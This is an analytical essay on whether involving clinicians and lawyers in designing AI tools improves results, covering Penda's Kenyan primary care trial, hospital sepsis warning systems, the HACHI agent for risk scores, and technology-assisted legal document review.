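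Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). The tool cost about four US cents per patient. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, unlike in the earlier study, so the benefit may not require much extra time.

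The main measure of whether patients did better was treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, an unplanned escalation to emergency or higher-level care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. It occurred within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. Michigan Public reported the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead readers into thinking that fewer patients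 in the AI group had one.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 20 per 1,000 patients to 10, but that was probably too much to expect. Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves. If the tool prevented 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as in the 2025 study, and one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, it would prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, another investigator, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

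Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. It began four days after the 2025 study ended, in mostly the same clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. The trial also added no incentives to use it. But low numbers can't fully explain why notes improved while outcomes were similar. The researchers also checked specific decisions, including whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly and diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition, and found no improvement in any of them. Some of the estimates were imprecise, but these results give reason to suspect that the tool improved clinicians' notes more than their decisions.

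### What clinicians did with red alerts

The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 (91.8%), at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42, and neutral in 40. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 cases (28.4%).

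Most of the unjustified responses must have been to advice that the panel considered safe. Even if clinicians had mishandled all 82 neutral or unsafe alerts, 634 unjustified responses would remain. Clinicians rejected at least part of the advice in 805 cases, and at most 284 (35%) of these decisions were justified.

These clinicians had full authority to override the tool, but they should have accepted most of the advice they rejected. The panel judged from records, and could not always know that a patient had refused a test or couldn't afford a drug. Such gaps probably explain some of the 716 unjustified responses, but they would have to explain most of them to change this conclusion. Njeri told Michigan Public that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Clinicians who expect half the alerts to be unhelpful may stop reading the rest carefully.

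The review shows much less about how many of the AI's mistakes clinicians catch. It included only 42 unsafe alerts, and because it sampled only red alerts, it left out every case in which the tool failed to flag a problem. The 2025 study suggests that such cases are common. Physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's final verdict on the treatment was green. Penda had added the green tick to save clinicians from waiting for an alert. It probably does, but it may also reassure them about a plan that needs another look. Testing for convenience would not reveal this problem, because clinicians who are wrongly reassured would not notice anything to report.

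### Which version to compare with

Korom and colleagues write that their results required both an implementation that suited clinicians' work and active deployment. Neither the 2025 study nor the trial could test whether the implementation had to suit clinicians' work, because neither included, for comparison, a version 2 that Penda had built without clinicians' feedback. The closest comparison, between versions 1 and 2, shows that a tool reaches many more visits when it runs automatically than when clinicians must request it, but the versions differed in too many ways for the comparison to show who should design such tools.

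Penda could have used its existing shadow mode to compare a generic medical prompt with the one it had refined with clinicians. It could have sent the same notes to GPT-4o with each prompt and asked physicians to rate both sets of advice. It would have needed a three-arm trial only to measure the effect of taking part in the design.

Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians annotate errors in AI-written medical summaries, then revised the prompts. With this approach, researchers can count errors before and after clinicians' corrections. This tests whether clinicians' knowledge is useful, but not whether they need authority over the tool, since they can mark errors for developers to fix without making any decisions about it.

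Agweyu and colleagues also mention two other randomised trials of chatbots from 2026. Li and colleagues (*Nature Health*) tested a "community-codesigned" chatbot for primary care, and Tao and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*) tested one that helps patients move from primary to specialist care. Codesign with a community draws on what patients know, which may differ from what a clinical officer knows about a crowded clinic. As at Penda, if a codesigned chatbot did better than usual care, that would not show that codesign was the reason.

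## Hospital warning systems: vendor defaults and local design

Hundreds of American hospitals have used the same commercial model to warn staff about sepsis, while a few have built warning systems with their own nurses and doctors. The commercial model did badly when outside researchers tested it, and the developers of some local systems have reported fewer deaths. Advocates of codesign like to compare the two, but the systems differ in much more than who designed them.

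### From a patient's record to an alert

A warning model takes information from a patient's record, such as age, pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, and turns it into a score. Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, was a penalised logistic regression. In this kind of model, every item has a weight, which developers estimate from past patients. The penalty keeps weights small unless the data clearly support larger ones. The software adds up the weights that apply to a patient to get a total, *z*, and converts it into a score between 0 and 100:

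score = 100 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Suppose *z* starts at −4 and rises by 0.8 for a fast pulse, 1.2 for low blood pressure and 1.5 for high lactate, which can mean that tissues are short of oxygen. A patient with only a fast pulse scores 4, while a patient with all three scores 38. Many newer models add up a large number of small decision trees instead, so a fast pulse can count for more in a patient who also has a fever.

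Someone then has to decide what triggers an alert. Penda's team did this mostly with examples in a prompt, but a hospital that uses a numerical score has to choose a threshold. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, and the hospital is considering three thresholds.

| Threshold | Sepsis cases flagged | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
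| 40 | 12 | 28 | 19 | 39% |
| 20 | 24 | 16 | 96 | 20% |
| 10 | 32 | 8 | 288 | 10% |

Lowering the threshold from 40 to 20 finds 12 more patients and adds 77 false alarms, or about six for each additional patient. Lowering it again to 10 finds another eight patients but adds 192 false alarms, or 24 for each. The hospital should choose a threshold of 10 over 20 only if missing a case is more than 24 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

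This assumes that staff respond to the same share of alerts at both thresholds. If they act on 90% of alerts at a threshold of 20, but only 50% at 10 because there are so many more, the more sensitive setting will help fewer people: they will reach about 16 patients with sepsis, compared with 22 at the higher threshold. Nurses are well placed to predict this because they know how many interruptions they can handle in a shift.

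However, no threshold can make a model useful if its scores don't separate patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. Researchers measure this separation by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Epic's first model

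Epic developed and validated its first sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a check of the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review of sepsis research, the model flagged only 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of its flags were correct. In 1,000 such hospitalisations, it would flag about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases and raise nearly 160 false alarms.

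This study compared a model's predictions with what happened to patients. Because it did not compare patients treated with and without the alerts, it can't show whether the alerts reduced or increased deaths.

Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced interruptions, but the model would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. Its AUC would have stayed at 0.63, even if a committee of nurses had full control of the threshold.

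The dispute over labels matters more for codesign, because clinicians can choose the definition of sepsis, as they did at Duke. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an investigator accepted that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but said that Epic had defined sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise and of little use to clinicians.

The model also learned partly from doctors' actions. It used antibiotics as a predictor, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. Most emergency nurses could have told the developers that an alert is of little use after a patient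 has started antibiotics.

Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A default that is tolerable at one hospital could therefore be useless at another.

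### What Epic and its customers changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. This version used decision trees instead of logistic regression, addressed criticisms of how Epic had built the first model, and let each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, although more than 100 organisations still used the original.

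*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, with version 1 running silently for comparison. Version 2 performed better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. To compare the hospitals fairly, the researchers found the score at each one that would flag 60% of sepsis cases.

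| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that flags 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would flag a far smaller share of its sepsis cases than Emory does. This is good evidence against using one threshold for every hospital, even with a locally retrained model. An analyst with local records can find the score that flags 60% of cases without consulting clinicians, but nurses and doctors are needed to decide whether 60% is the right target.

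The last row of the table shows another local problem. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model misses all of them, a threshold that flags 60% of the remaining cases flags only about 42% of all cases. Retraining can't fix this, but emergency staff might be able to get blood to the laboratory sooner.

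False alarms remain a heavy burden on staff, who would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend silencing repeat alerts and having bedside nurses or team meetings screen the rest. All four health systems had retrained version 2 on local data before using it, so the study can't separate the benefit of retraining from that of Epic's new model. It also didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

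### Nurses as the link between model and doctor

At Duke, clinicians made more of the decisions. They chose to build Sepsis Watch after finding no validated model for predicting sepsis in emergency patients. Nurses from the rapid response team, which looks after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, screened its alerts and phoned emergency doctors about them.

The Duke team also considered those nurses' workload when setting the threshold. Sendak and colleagues report that the team decided up to four high-risk alerts an hour was ideal for one nurse. In practice, the model flagged only about seven high-risk patients a day, and another 14 already met the criteria for sepsis, so the limit probably mattered only at busy times. Patients went on the treatment list only after an emergency physician had confirmed the diagnosis.

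Nurses changed the software as well as the threshold. The designers had planned a screen that only displayed scores, but after repeated meetings with the rapid response nurses, it became a tool for tracking each patient's treatment. The first version let a nurse "snooze" a patient, which hid that patient from the screen for 12 hours, but the second kept every patient visible. A committee of nurses, doctors and administrators had to approve all later changes. The nurses involved were codesigners, but the emergency physicians who received the phone calls had varying degrees of influence.

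The benefit to patients is less clear because Sendak and colleagues published only baseline results. Before launch, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. The team planned to compare these figures with results after launch, and decided against randomisation partly because the pilot took place at one hospital. That comparison can't separate the model's effect from the effects of other changes introduced with it, including a nurse assigned to phone doctors about sepsis and a weekly report on missed treatments. A nurse with a tablet and a simple checklist might have produced much of any improvement without the model.

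Involving clinicians also didn't stop Duke's team from using antibiotics as a predictor, a problem that critics found in Epic's model. The team deliberately included antibiotics and lactate tests because information about what doctors had done improved predictions. This may do less harm at Duke, where the system also tracks whether patients receive the rest of their treatment, but it weakens the argument that Epic made the same choice because it hadn't asked clinicians.

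Sepsis Watch also took about 8,000 staff hours, roughly four people's work for a year, not counting the many students and trainees who helped. Some of that work built infrastructure Duke has since reused for other projects. A small hospital couldn't easily build its own system, but it can buy Epic's model and use its limited time to set the alert threshold and plan how staff respond.

### Fewer deaths after prompt responses to TREWS

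There are results on patient deaths for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Mirugwe says that nurses and intensive care doctors had sustained input into it and calls this codesign, though sustained input could also mean consultation.

In a 2022 study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours with those whose alert was not. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7% (9.4% to 27.0%). Among patients whom the system also flagged as high risk, the difference was 4.5 points, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

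The study compares patients whose alerts got a prompt response with patients whose alerts got a late response or none. Both groups had the tool, so the study doesn't compare TREWS with no tool or with one designed without clinicians. Clinicians may also respond promptly for reasons that affect survival anyway. For example, suppose half of the alerts go off on quiet shifts, when 14% of patients with sepsis die, and half on busy shifts, when 18% die. If staff promptly confirm 80% of alerts on quiet shifts and 20% on busy ones, deaths will be 14.8% among patients with prompt confirmation and 17.2% among the rest. The gap is 2.4 points even though the alerts had no effect on survival, and adjusting for how ill the patients were wouldn't remove it.

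This study did not randomly assign clinicians or patients to groups, although Mirugwe calls it a trial. To assess codesign, it would have been more useful to compare TREWS with the system it replaced. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* draws on interviews with 20 clinicians at one of the hospitals using TREWS, and reports that the hospital had previously relied on simple pop-up alerts in Epic's software. If the hospital had kept those alerts on some randomly chosen wards, it could have compared deaths under the two systems, though they differed in their models as well as in how much clinicians had shaped them.

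### CONCERN and the knowledge in nurses' charts

CONCERN, an early warning system for general deterioration, has stronger evidence. It relies on worried nurses checking a patient more often and writing more comments than hospital policy requires, sometimes before the pulse or blood pressure has changed much. Other staff rarely read those comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. CONCERN's model uses these patterns to update a green, yellow or red icon every hour, which the patient's nurses and doctors can all see without being interrupted.

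Two researchers with nursing backgrounds, Sarah Rossetti and Kenrick Cato, came up with the idea for the tool. Their team asked nurses and prescribers about the data and how the display would fit into their work. Most ward nurses were consulted at best, yet their knowledge was central to the tool because the model learned it from their charts. A hospital can therefore benefit from what nurses know without giving them any say in the design.

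Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to show the system's icon or continue with usual care. The trial ran for a year at each health system and included 60,893 hospital encounters. The risk of death was 35.6% lower on units with CONCERN (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778), and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower (0.925, 0.861 to 0.993). Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely (1.249, 1.093 to 1.426). The investigators suggest that staff recognised trouble sooner and moved patients in time. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025, and a correction followed.

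A fall of about a third in deaths is a large effect for a coloured icon. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. But the usual-care group happened to include 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group only nine, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. The trial's adjusted figure, which accounts for this, implies one death prevented for nearly 300 patients.

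The trial also counted only a patient's first serious event, so someone who was transferred unexpectedly to intensive care and later died there counted as a transfer, not a death. If the two groups had been the same size, the CONCERN group would have had about 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers on the raw figures. Even if all 58 extra patients had died, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain, so the extra transfers could make the result look larger than it was but can't explain all of it.

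In a smaller discrepancy, the summary describes hospital stays as 11.2% shorter with CONCERN, but the average stays it reports, 157.9 hours with CONCERN and 172.7 hours without, differ by 8.6%. The adjusted estimate is also 8.6%.

All of this evidence compares using a tool with using none. CONCERN's developers also ran the trial, so it would be valuable for an outside team to repeat it at other hospitals, especially because nurses there may chart differently.

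### Local systems that did not help

Local work doesn't reliably benefit patients. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of warning tools, describes a randomised trial with 19,116 patients at one US hospital. Researchers had validated a warning score on the hospital's general wards, and few patients who stayed out of danger triggered an alert. They then sent real-time alerts about some patients to the nurse manager. Among the patients the score identified, those whose alerts reached the nurse manager were just as likely to die or go to intensive care as those whose alerts didn't. The alerts may have made no difference because they didn't lead to any particular action.

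*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomised trials of warning systems and found no clear effect of predictive models on deaths. The odds ratio compared with standard care was 1.22, with a 95% credible interval from 0.61 to 2.31, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or serious harm. The analysis of deaths, which also covered other kinds of monitoring, included only 13,716 observations. CONCERN alone had more than four times as many, but it reported hazard ratios, which the reviewers didn't combine with odds ratios. The pooled result is a reason for caution about predictive alerts in general, but it doesn't contradict CONCERN.

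Evidence on delays is somewhat better. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial of machine-learning alerts at a hospital in Thailand. When staff had the alerts, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care, which again included no such tool.

### Whether codesign explains the contrast

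Mirugwe argues that codesign appears to be a major reason TREWS has done better than Epic's model, but acknowledges that the two differ in their training data, their definition of sepsis, the hospitals that used them and the support they received. Any of these could account for the difference in performance.

The studies also measured different things. Researchers tested Epic's first model on how well it predicted sepsis, and TREWS on whether patients were less likely to die when clinicians responded promptly to its alerts. Whether patients benefit depends on the hospital's response as well as the model's accuracy, so a mediocre model might help them and an excellent one might not. Accuracy is also hard to compare between hospitals, because one that defines sepsis broadly will tend to find that more of its alerts are correct. By Duke's definition, over 20% of adults admitted through its emergency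 department develop sepsis, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*.

Epic's second model is a better test of what can improve without codesign. Its AUC rose at all four health systems after the vendor changed the model and hospitals retrained it on their own patients. Hospitals can do this retraining without giving front-line staff a vote. However, Epic made its changes after clinicians and other researchers had published their criticisms. The vendor may therefore have learned from clinicians anyway, but four years late and after hundreds of hospitals had used the first model.

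Financial interests also complicate the comparison. Several investigators in the TREWS study disclosed ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system, and Epic had an interest in defending its product. Researchers outside Epic carried out the 2021 validation of its model, so the vendor's default faced a harder test than the systems that staff helped shape.

The best available evidence supports local validation and a planned response to alerts. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, reviewed 54 randomised trials, including 15 of tools for prediction or decision support. They concluded that the results of these 15 were mixed and depended on how well the tools fitted into clinical work. Staff can help fit the tools into that work, but the review didn't test whether they need to share in the decisions. A fairer test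 would use Epic's second model, retrained at every hospital, and let staff at a randomly selected half of the hospitals choose the threshold and response.

### Risk scores built by clinicians and AI agents

AI agents could let clinicians shape a model using far fewer resources. Jean Feng and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) describe one approach, HACHI, in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026). An AI agent reads clinical notes, suggests facts that might predict an outcome, fits statistical models and selects which facts to include. A team of clinicians and data scientists then examines the results and revises the agent's instructions, and the cycle repeats.

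The team can inspect every step of the agent's work, including how it defined a symptom and which notes it classified as mentioning one. This lets a clinician object to a particular definition instead of only saying that a score looks wrong. In *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), HACHI's developers report that clinicians' feedback went well beyond what they had expected. The developers have not yet worked out how often, and at which steps, people should intervene.

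The UCSF team tried using HACHI to predict traumatic brain injury in children who arrive at an emergency department with a head injury, and acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) in adults having surgery. HospiMedica's *AI Framework Helps Clinicians Create Trustworthy Risk Prediction Tools* (2026) reports that HACHI did better than commonly used approaches on both. The brain injury model needed only five signs and symptoms. The teams reached strong models after three or four rounds of feedback, totaling less than eight hours.

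Those eight hours aren't comparable with Duke's 8,000, because most of Duke's went on things a prediction model doesn't provide, such as live data, staff training and a working relationship between nurses and emergency doctors. The UCSF team has not yet tested its models in clinical use, so there are no results on deaths or delays. The clinicians who correct the agent may also not be the ones who later receive the scores. If so, those receiving the scores would have had no more say than they did with Epic's default.

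But with HACHI, the team could easily make one missing comparison by saving the model from the first round, before clinicians have corrected anything, and testing both it and the final model on the same new patients. If the final model detects more brain injuries with no more false alarms, the clinicians' feedback is the most likely reason, provided the agent had the same computing time and number of attempts without them as with them.

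## Document review software designed with lawyers

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, a process known as discovery. A large company may have to search millions of emails for the few thousand that matter. In a case against the tobacco company Philip Morris, the US government needed 25 archivists and lawyers for six months to read about 200,000 White House emails that matched a list of keywords. They had no time to sample the other 19.8 million. According to Delgado and colleagues, this experience led Jason Baron, a lawyer and director of litigation at the National Archives, to propose what became the Legal Track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Computer scientists then joined the project.

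### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a review finds. Precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant, like the share of a hospital's alerts that are correct. Suppose 500 of 10,000 documents are relevant, and software selects 600, of which 400 are relevant. Its recall is 400/500, or 80%, and its precision is 400/600, or 67%. A reviewer who marked every document irrelevant would be right 95% of the time but have a recall of zero.

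Researchers often combine the two measures in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Here F1 is 73%. The score is always nearer the lower of precision and recall, so a team can't do well by selecting every document. The track's coordinators cared more about recall, because lawyers usually request "all" documents on a subject, but low precision wastes lawyers' time.

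### A simulated lawsuit

Lawyers associated with the Sedona Conference, a legal think tank, invented lawsuits and wrote requests for documents. Teams from universities and companies then searched real records for those documents, first in files from tobacco companies and later in files from Enron, the collapsed energy company. From 2008, each request in the track's main simulation had a "Topic Authority", a senior lawyer who decided what counted as relevant.

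Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues (2009), in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, describe the exercise in which 11 teams tackled seven requests in a collection of 569,034 email messages:

1. Each team could question the lawyer for up to ten hours, by phone or email, or ask for rulings on example documents.
2. The team classified every message as relevant or irrelevant, using any mixture of software and human reading.
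3. Law students and professional reviewers judged a sample of messages, following the lawyer's guidelines. The sample included messages that no team had selected, in case all the teams had missed something.
4. Teams appealed against judgements they thought were wrong, and the lawyer made the final decision.

Teams that appealed won between 73% and 99% of their appeals, depending on the team and the request. On one request, teams appealed so rarely that Hedin and colleagues considered the scores unreliable.

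The lawyers' rulings could be hard to guess. For a request about destroying documents, the lawyer treated automatic warnings that a mailbox was nearly full as relevant, since they ask people to delete messages. Software that searched only for mentions of shredding would have missed them.

Delgado and colleagues call this codesign, and the label fits part of the exercise. The lawyers' decisions about what counted as relevant and how to measure success were binding, while the teams chose their own algorithms. The reviewers who read the sample had much less influence. Delgado and colleagues also note that the lawyers and computer scientists often had similar professional status. This probably made it easier for the scientists to defer to the lawyers, an advantage that a junior associate dealing with a software vendor would not have.

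### Software compared with manual review

In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) used the 2009 results to compare technology-assisted review with manual review. They took five sets of results from two teams, the search company H5 and the University of Waterloo. They used the law students' and professional reviewers' judgements on the sample to estimate how manual review of the whole collection would have gone.

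| Subject of request | Recall, assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destroying documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
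| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The average difference in precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in recall was not statistically significant. The two teams read only 1.9% of the documents on average, so their method was much cheaper. The rarity of relevant messages helps explain the very low precision of manual review. Only about 1,500 of the 569,034 messages concerned prepaid deals, so reviewers who wrongly accepted 4% of the others would have a precision of 5%.

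Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed. They judged 65% relevant on any reasonable reading, such as an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11am. Another 31% were relevant only under the lawyer's definition, and 4% were debatable. Closer contact with the lawyer might have prevented many of the misunderstandings in the second group, but would have done little to prevent errors by tired or careless reviewers.

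The result of this comparison applies only to very good teams. Grossman and Cormack chose the two of 11 teams that they thought most likely to beat manual review, though they corrected their statistics for this selection. In Hedin and colleagues' figures, the other teams made 12 submissions for the same five requests. Six of these had a higher F1 than the manual reviewers, but only one had higher recall, and the average recall of the 12 was 38%. Some of the other teams were testing a single technique and did not expect it to find everything.

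Grossman and Cormack were also evaluating their own work. Cormack worked on Waterloo's entry, and Grossman was the lawyer who decided appeals on the request about destroying documents, the only request H5 attempted. Teams could give the deciding lawyer their reasons for an appeal, but nobody argued for the reviewers. Grossman and Cormack reply that some of the reviewers' mistakes were never appealed, which made manual review look better than it was.

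### How much the lawyers contributed

The main comparison can't separate the lawyers' contribution from the algorithm's, because the manual reviewers also worked from the lawyer's guidelines. Differences between the teams provide some evidence about the lawyers' contribution. Hedin and colleagues left out the request with unreliable scores and found a correlation of 0.42 between the time a team spent with the lawyer and its F1 score. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.73, so there may be no relationship. Their figures give a stronger correlation, about 0.55, when each submission is compared only with others for the same request.

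Teams that spent more time with the lawyer did not always score higher. On the football request, Waterloo spent nearly five hours with the lawyer and reached an F1 of 83%, while a team that never consulted the lawyer reached 27%. But on the accounting request, the company Clearwell Systems spent over seven hours with the lawyer and scored 62%, while Waterloo spent just over two hours and scored 76%. The lawyers' account, published by the TREC Legal Track, suggests that the quality of a team's questions mattered more than the time. The lawyers found it most useful when a team showed them particular documents and asked about borderline cases, but few teams did this enough.

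The correlation may have other causes, as in the surveys of workplace software. For example, diligent teams may both ask more questions and write better software. Knowing the lawyer's views also helps a team choose which judgements to appeal.

The choice of algorithm does not fully explain the results either. H5 wrote large numbers of narrow search queries, while Waterloo trained a program originally developed to filter spam, and both had an F1 of about 80%. Across its four requests, Waterloo used about ten hours of lawyers' time and 118 hours of its own searching and reading. If those ten hours were decisive, a firm could get most of the benefit of involving a senior lawyer at little cost. To find out, researchers could give several groups the same software and randomly choose which ones may question the lawyer.

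### A check that opponents can demand

The track's way of measuring errors soon reached the courts. In 2011 Andrew Peck, a federal judge in New York, wrote that if someone challenged the use of such software, he might care less about the science behind it than about its recall and precision. In his 2012 opinion in Moore v. Publicis, quoted in Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*, he cited their article and wrote that the goal is higher recall and precision at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. According to Delgado and colleagues, litigants first used technology-assisted review in a civil case that year, and it has since spread through American courts. Opposing parties now often negotiate how to use it.

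A validation protocol sets out how the parties will measure whether a search has worked. This matters because a missed document leaves no trace, unlike an invented citation in a court filing, which the other side can look up. In the earlier example, the software discards 9,400 documents. If a lawyer read a random sample of 940 and found ten relevant ones, that would suggest about 100 among all the discarded documents and a recall of 400/(400 + 100), or 80%. With only ten relevant documents in the sample, the true recall could easily be 70% or 90%, so the other side might reasonably ask for a larger sample.

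The opposing lawyer can make this request without understanding the algorithm or caring who designed it. The method may be the most durable result of the lawyers' work on the Legal Track, since it applies equally to software that no lawyer helped to build. It also depends on conditions that hospitals lack. Lawyers already had rules about what a reasonable search required, and their opponents have a strong interest in finding mistakes in the search.

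### Language models take the same test

Lawyers train older review software by labelling documents, but they can give a language model written instructions. *Beyond the Bar*, from the software company Relativity and the consultancy Redgrave Data, was the first study to use GPT-4 in this way in a live case. The prompt was based on the kind of protocol lawyers already write for human reviewers.

In June 2026 Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave published a larger comparison, using 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. An expert lawyer judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. Relativity's language model tool, aiR, had 88% recall and 29% precision. A team of contract lawyers working with Relativity's older learning software had 64% recall and 39% precision. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* (2026) that the language model review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time,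 while the 24-person team took 1,123 hours.

In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalyse the data and argue that the comparison was unequal. The language model's choices were final, but contract lawyers could reject what the older software selected. If the lawyers could reject either tool's selections, recall would be 60% with the language model and 64% with the older software. If both tools' choices were final, recall would be 88% and 97%, but reaching 97% would mean handing over about three-quarters of the collection.

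A more useful comparison is with another older algorithm, which Cormack and Grossman developed themselves. After training on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' judgements, it did about as well as the language model. Its judgements also matched the expert's slightly more often than the contract lawyers' did, so an algorithm can apparently avoid repeating some of the mistakes in its training data.

The contract lawyers had seen most of the missing documents. The older software showed them about 71 of the 73 documents that the expert considered relevant, and they rejected about 24. The team's standard validation check still reported 100% recall because, Cameron explains, it could not detect relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. A protocol therefore needs to sample the documents that people reject as well as those that the software discards.

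The expert's judgement was not a perfect standard either. The expert and the contract lawyers agreed on only 32% of the documents that either marked relevant. Cormack and Grossman say that such disagreement is common and doesn't make either side unreasonable. This view is slightly at odds with their 2011 finding that only 4% of reviewers' misses were debatable, although those reviewers had detailed guidelines.

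Keeling and colleagues later showed the expert the AI's reasoning on 151 documents that the expert had marked irrelevant. The expert changed ten of them to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron sees this as automation bias, the tendency to scrutinise a polished answer too little, but the AI may have been right. The study had no second expert to settle the question, and it did not test whether the AI's reasoning could also lead the expert to change correct decisions.

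None of these comparisons measures the effect of having lawyers write the instructions. Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential, so outsiders can't test them. As at Penda, the firm could compare a generic prompt with the final version, using the 1,000 documents the expert has already judged, provided its lawyers had not used those documents to improve the prompt.

### What lawyers still decide

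Lawyers still define relevance and decide how much effort a search deserves. They should also decide how many irrelevant documents to accept to find more relevant ones, but the software can restrict that choice. Cormack and Grossman found only two workable settings in Relativity's language model tool, one strict and one liberal, and no principled way to choose between them. Cormack and Grossman's own algorithm lets a lawyer choose any setting in between and see its estimated recall.

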